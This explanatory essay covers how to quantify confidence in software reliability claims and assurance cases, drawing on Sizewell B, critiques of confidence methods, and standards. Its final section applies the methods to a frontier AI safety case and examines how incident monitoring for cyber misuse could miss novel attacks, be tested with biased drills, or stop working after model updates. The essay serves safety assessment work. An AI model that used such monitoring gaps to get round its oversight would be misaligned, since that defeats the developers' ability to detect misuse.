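Bishop and colleagues worked out how doubt about a claim affects the chance that the system fails on its next demand. Suppose an assessor believes, with probability 1 − x, that the pfd is no higher than y, and is unwilling to say anything more. The most pessimistic reading puts the pfd at exactly y with probability 1 − x and at 1 with probability x. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

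y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

In the pharmacy example, y is 0.001 and x is 0.11, so the chance of failure may be as high as 0.111. That is one prescription in nine, compared with a claimed pfd of one in a thousand.

The result is high because the formula treats any doubt about the claim as a chance that the system always fails. If the profile is slightly wrong, the true pfd might be 0.002, but the formula counts it as 1. Even a claim with y = 0 would give 0.11, because the result can never be lower than the doubt.

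Bishop and colleagues had in mind a real argument from the early 1990s, when British regulators licensed the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement for the reactor's main protection system was a pfd of 0.0001. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review of the whole plant showed that 0.001 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in 0.0001, they could safely treat 0.001 as the true value.

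That reasoning needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, according to the formula. With 99% confidence, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.0101, ten times the figure the regulators accepted. Bishop and colleagues report that it was unclear how confident the assessors were or needed to be.

Observed successes quickly reduce the pessimism. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005, which gives a worst case of 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.00057. The next table applies the same method to the pharmacy program.

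| Further demands without a failure | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 50 | 0.0019 |
| 500 | 0.0011 |

A few demands make such a difference because a system that nearly always fails would soon fail one. But the calculation assumes that the oracle is perfect and that the demands match real use, and both assumptions are in doubt. Fifty more passes marked by the same reference table would prove little. The assessor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect parts, such as 50 of the pharmacy's own prescriptions, drawn at random, run on the installed program and checked by several pharmacists without the table.

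As with a replacement protection system, the worst case never falls below the original claim, here 0.001, unless the program might be perfect. The 0.111 figure applies only to a single demand. An assessor with these beliefs should give a run of 1,000 demands without failures at least a 33% chance, which is the 89% chance that the claim is true multiplied by the 37% chance that a program with a pfd of 0.001 completes the run. Using 0.111 for each demand would make such a run practically impossible.

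### Should anyone calculate confidence?

The 5%, 3% and 2% in the pharmacy example are judgements, and researchers disagree about whether calculations with such numbers can be trusted. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that separate disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then alter it so that the method gave an implausible answer.

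They succeeded with nine of the 12. Two of the others came with no worked example they could copy, and the third's example wasn't suitable. (*Assurance 2.0* credits them with showing that all 12 can give implausible results, which overstates it.)

One common fault was that a method could hide missing evidence. Suppose a case claims that a system controls all 21 of its hazards, with 99% confidence for 20 of them and no evidence for the last. A plain average still gives 94% confidence in the whole claim. Graydon and Holloway also found that some results depended on how the analyst happened to divide up the hazards.

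They found little evidence that the methods work. For one method, researchers asked 31 master's students to judge arguments and compared their answers with the method's output. The two typically differed by about one step on a five-point scale, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, so some agreement was inevitable. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that the idea appealed to most of them.

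A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether experts judge better without it. The students' answers also differed by up to about one step when they judged the same argument twice. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a method, which seems right when a number might determine whether a dangerous system goes into service.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example in favour of numerical estimates and one against relying on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number would have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

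In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying the confidence levels of the claims or, more cautiously, adding the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because in a large assurance case the resulting confidence is always very low and hardly depends on the content of the argument. They now choose a rule based on how the claims support the conclusion. The table applies four of their rules to two claims held with 95% and 90% confidence.

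| How the two claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each is an independent reason to believe it | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Each covers a separate half of the problem | Take the average | 92.5% |
| One adds nothing to the other | Take the higher | 95% |
| Both must be true | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |

The bound holds only if all the conditions for statistical testing are met, so adding up the doubts about them is still the right cautious rule for the pharmacy example.

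Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the new method. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the logic of the case and dealt with its defeaters, so a case with no evidence for one hazard should fail review before the averaging rule is applied. This order protects the result only if the reviewers notice the missing evidence.

In one of the paper's own examples, though, adding a second line of evidence oddly lowers confidence. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Together these give 99.5% if they are independent. The paper then multiplies this by 90%, the confidence that the two are diverse and independent, and gets 89.5%. By the paper's own rule for overlapping claims, confidence should be at least the 95% from testing alone, even if the analysis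 adds nothing.

Another proposal, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), keeps three numbers for each claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A single probability can be the same for an assessor who knows nothing about an oracle and one who has mixed evidence about it. In the paper's example, confidence in the top claim falls as the opinion on one assumption moves from full belief to total disbelief. Varying assumptions this way shows which ones matter most, but not whether the final figure is accurate.

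SRI's *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, similarly has assessors use the summed doubt to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare cases, but not to make the overall decision. In the pharmacy example, the 5% doubt about the profile is a guess. If it were actually between 2% and 10%, the total doubt would be between 8% and 16%, and more tests would still be a poor way to reduce it.

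### What standards and guidance ask for

Standards don't usually require a total like this. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011 that IEC 61508 did not address how confident anyone should be that a system meets its safety rating. The standard's annex does give confidence levels for numbers of tests, but these cover only the statistical doubt. The supplier of the pharmacy program could meet the annex's figure and still have a 10% doubt about the other conditions.

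Suppliers also cite past operation as evidence, an argument known as "proven in use". The annex's rule for pooling this experience requires only a "similar" operational profile. This requirement is loose, since more use of one rare class raised the bound fortyfold in the five-class example. The oracle is also weak because it depends on people noticing and reporting failures. A thousand pharmacies may have made no complaints because the program was good or because staff were too busy to notice or report failures.

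British nuclear guidance puts more weight on independent checking. The safety principles that Bishop and colleagues quote call for a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished software, and for an independent assessment of the test programme. If the assessors find weaknesses in how the supplier produced the software, they must look for measures that compensate for those particular weaknesses. A government study group also discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the existing rule for risk, but nobody had adopted it by 2011.

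Kuball describes how EDF Energy tested a replacement for an obsolete controller that releases steam pressure in a controlled way. EDF could examine the manufacturer's development process only to a limited extent, so it used statistical testing to compensate. Engineers randomly varied the pressure changes in a model of the plant and compared the new controller's behaviour with that of two oracles, a model controller and the old controller. The tests exposed a setting the engineers had got wrong because they lacked information about the device's internal control method. After they corrected it, all the tests passed.

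For autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance-case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as part of a trend towards setting objectives and asking for a structured safety case instead of prescribing methods. Developers then choose their own evidence and must argue that it is enough. The templates help by listing likely defeaters and possible remedies.

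The table compares these approaches on the four threats to reliability evidence.

| Threat | IEC 61508 annex | EDF's statistical testing | Templates for autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile mismatch | Test data have the same distribution as real demands | Random tests from a model of expected use | Compare the features of test data with real data, and keep collecting data as use changes |
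| Biased selection | Test runs are independent | No test affects the result of another | Add critical situations and rare cases |
| Missed failures | An adequate mechanism detects any failure | A checker detects any failure | Validate and audit the tests, and justify the link between measurements and safety |
| Configuration change | Identical software version, when pooling experience | Correct any wrong setting and test again | Analyse the effects of a change, repeat earlier tests and release in stages |

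The first two approaches set conditions for a calculation, while the templates mostly offer ways to reduce a doubt. This difference matters most in the second row, because a developer who adds rare and critical cases must reweight the results before using them in a reliability claim.

The remedies for missed failures are also rather general. An audit can confirm that testers followed their procedure without revealing a mistake that the oracle and the system share. Planting failures from an independent source would test the oracle more directly.

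Simulation can also raise doubts about the configuration. Engineers sometimes have to alter a vehicle's behaviour so that it will run in a simulator. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that engineers justify each change before using the results in an assurance case. If a test isn't repeatable, they should also consider how much that lowers confidence in its result.

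### A safety case for the misuse of AI

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to the most capable AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. One claim in that safety case is that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same claim in their 2025 report. It is one of three that support a larger claim, that the developer can take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The larger claim holds only if every step in the response works, including detection and revising the safeguards. If the three claims were independent and the assessor were 95% confident in each, confidence in the larger claim would be about 86%.

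The evidence for detection has a defeater. To try out the method, the 2025 paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns how quickly monitoring detects an attack, not whether it can. Under Assurance 2.0, the assessor can then set the doubt aside when weighing the evidence.

In a real case, that assumption would remove the most serious doubt. Monitoring is the test oracle here, and an attack it can't detect leaves no record. Six months without a detected attack could mean that nobody attacked or that the monitoring missed every attempt.

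The developer could stage attacks to find out. If monitoring detected all of 300 staged attacks within a day, the developer could be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of attacks like those. That is useful evidence, but it falls short of "all", and the other three threats limit it further:

- Novel attacks are by definition unlike the ones that the developer has thought to stage, so the test profile can't match real use.
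- The selection is biased if the people who built the monitoring also choose the attacks, or if staff know when a drill is under way.
- The result applies to one version of the model and its monitoring, and an update to either may change what the monitoring can detect.

A claim that monitoring detects 99% of attacks of several named kinds would be easier to test and harder to misread. The developer would also have to say what happens when an attack isn't detected.

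According to the 2025 paper, Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough for a given system and risk. As Littlewood and Strigini advise for confidence levels, the developer and whoever reviews the case should agree on this threshold before testing starts.
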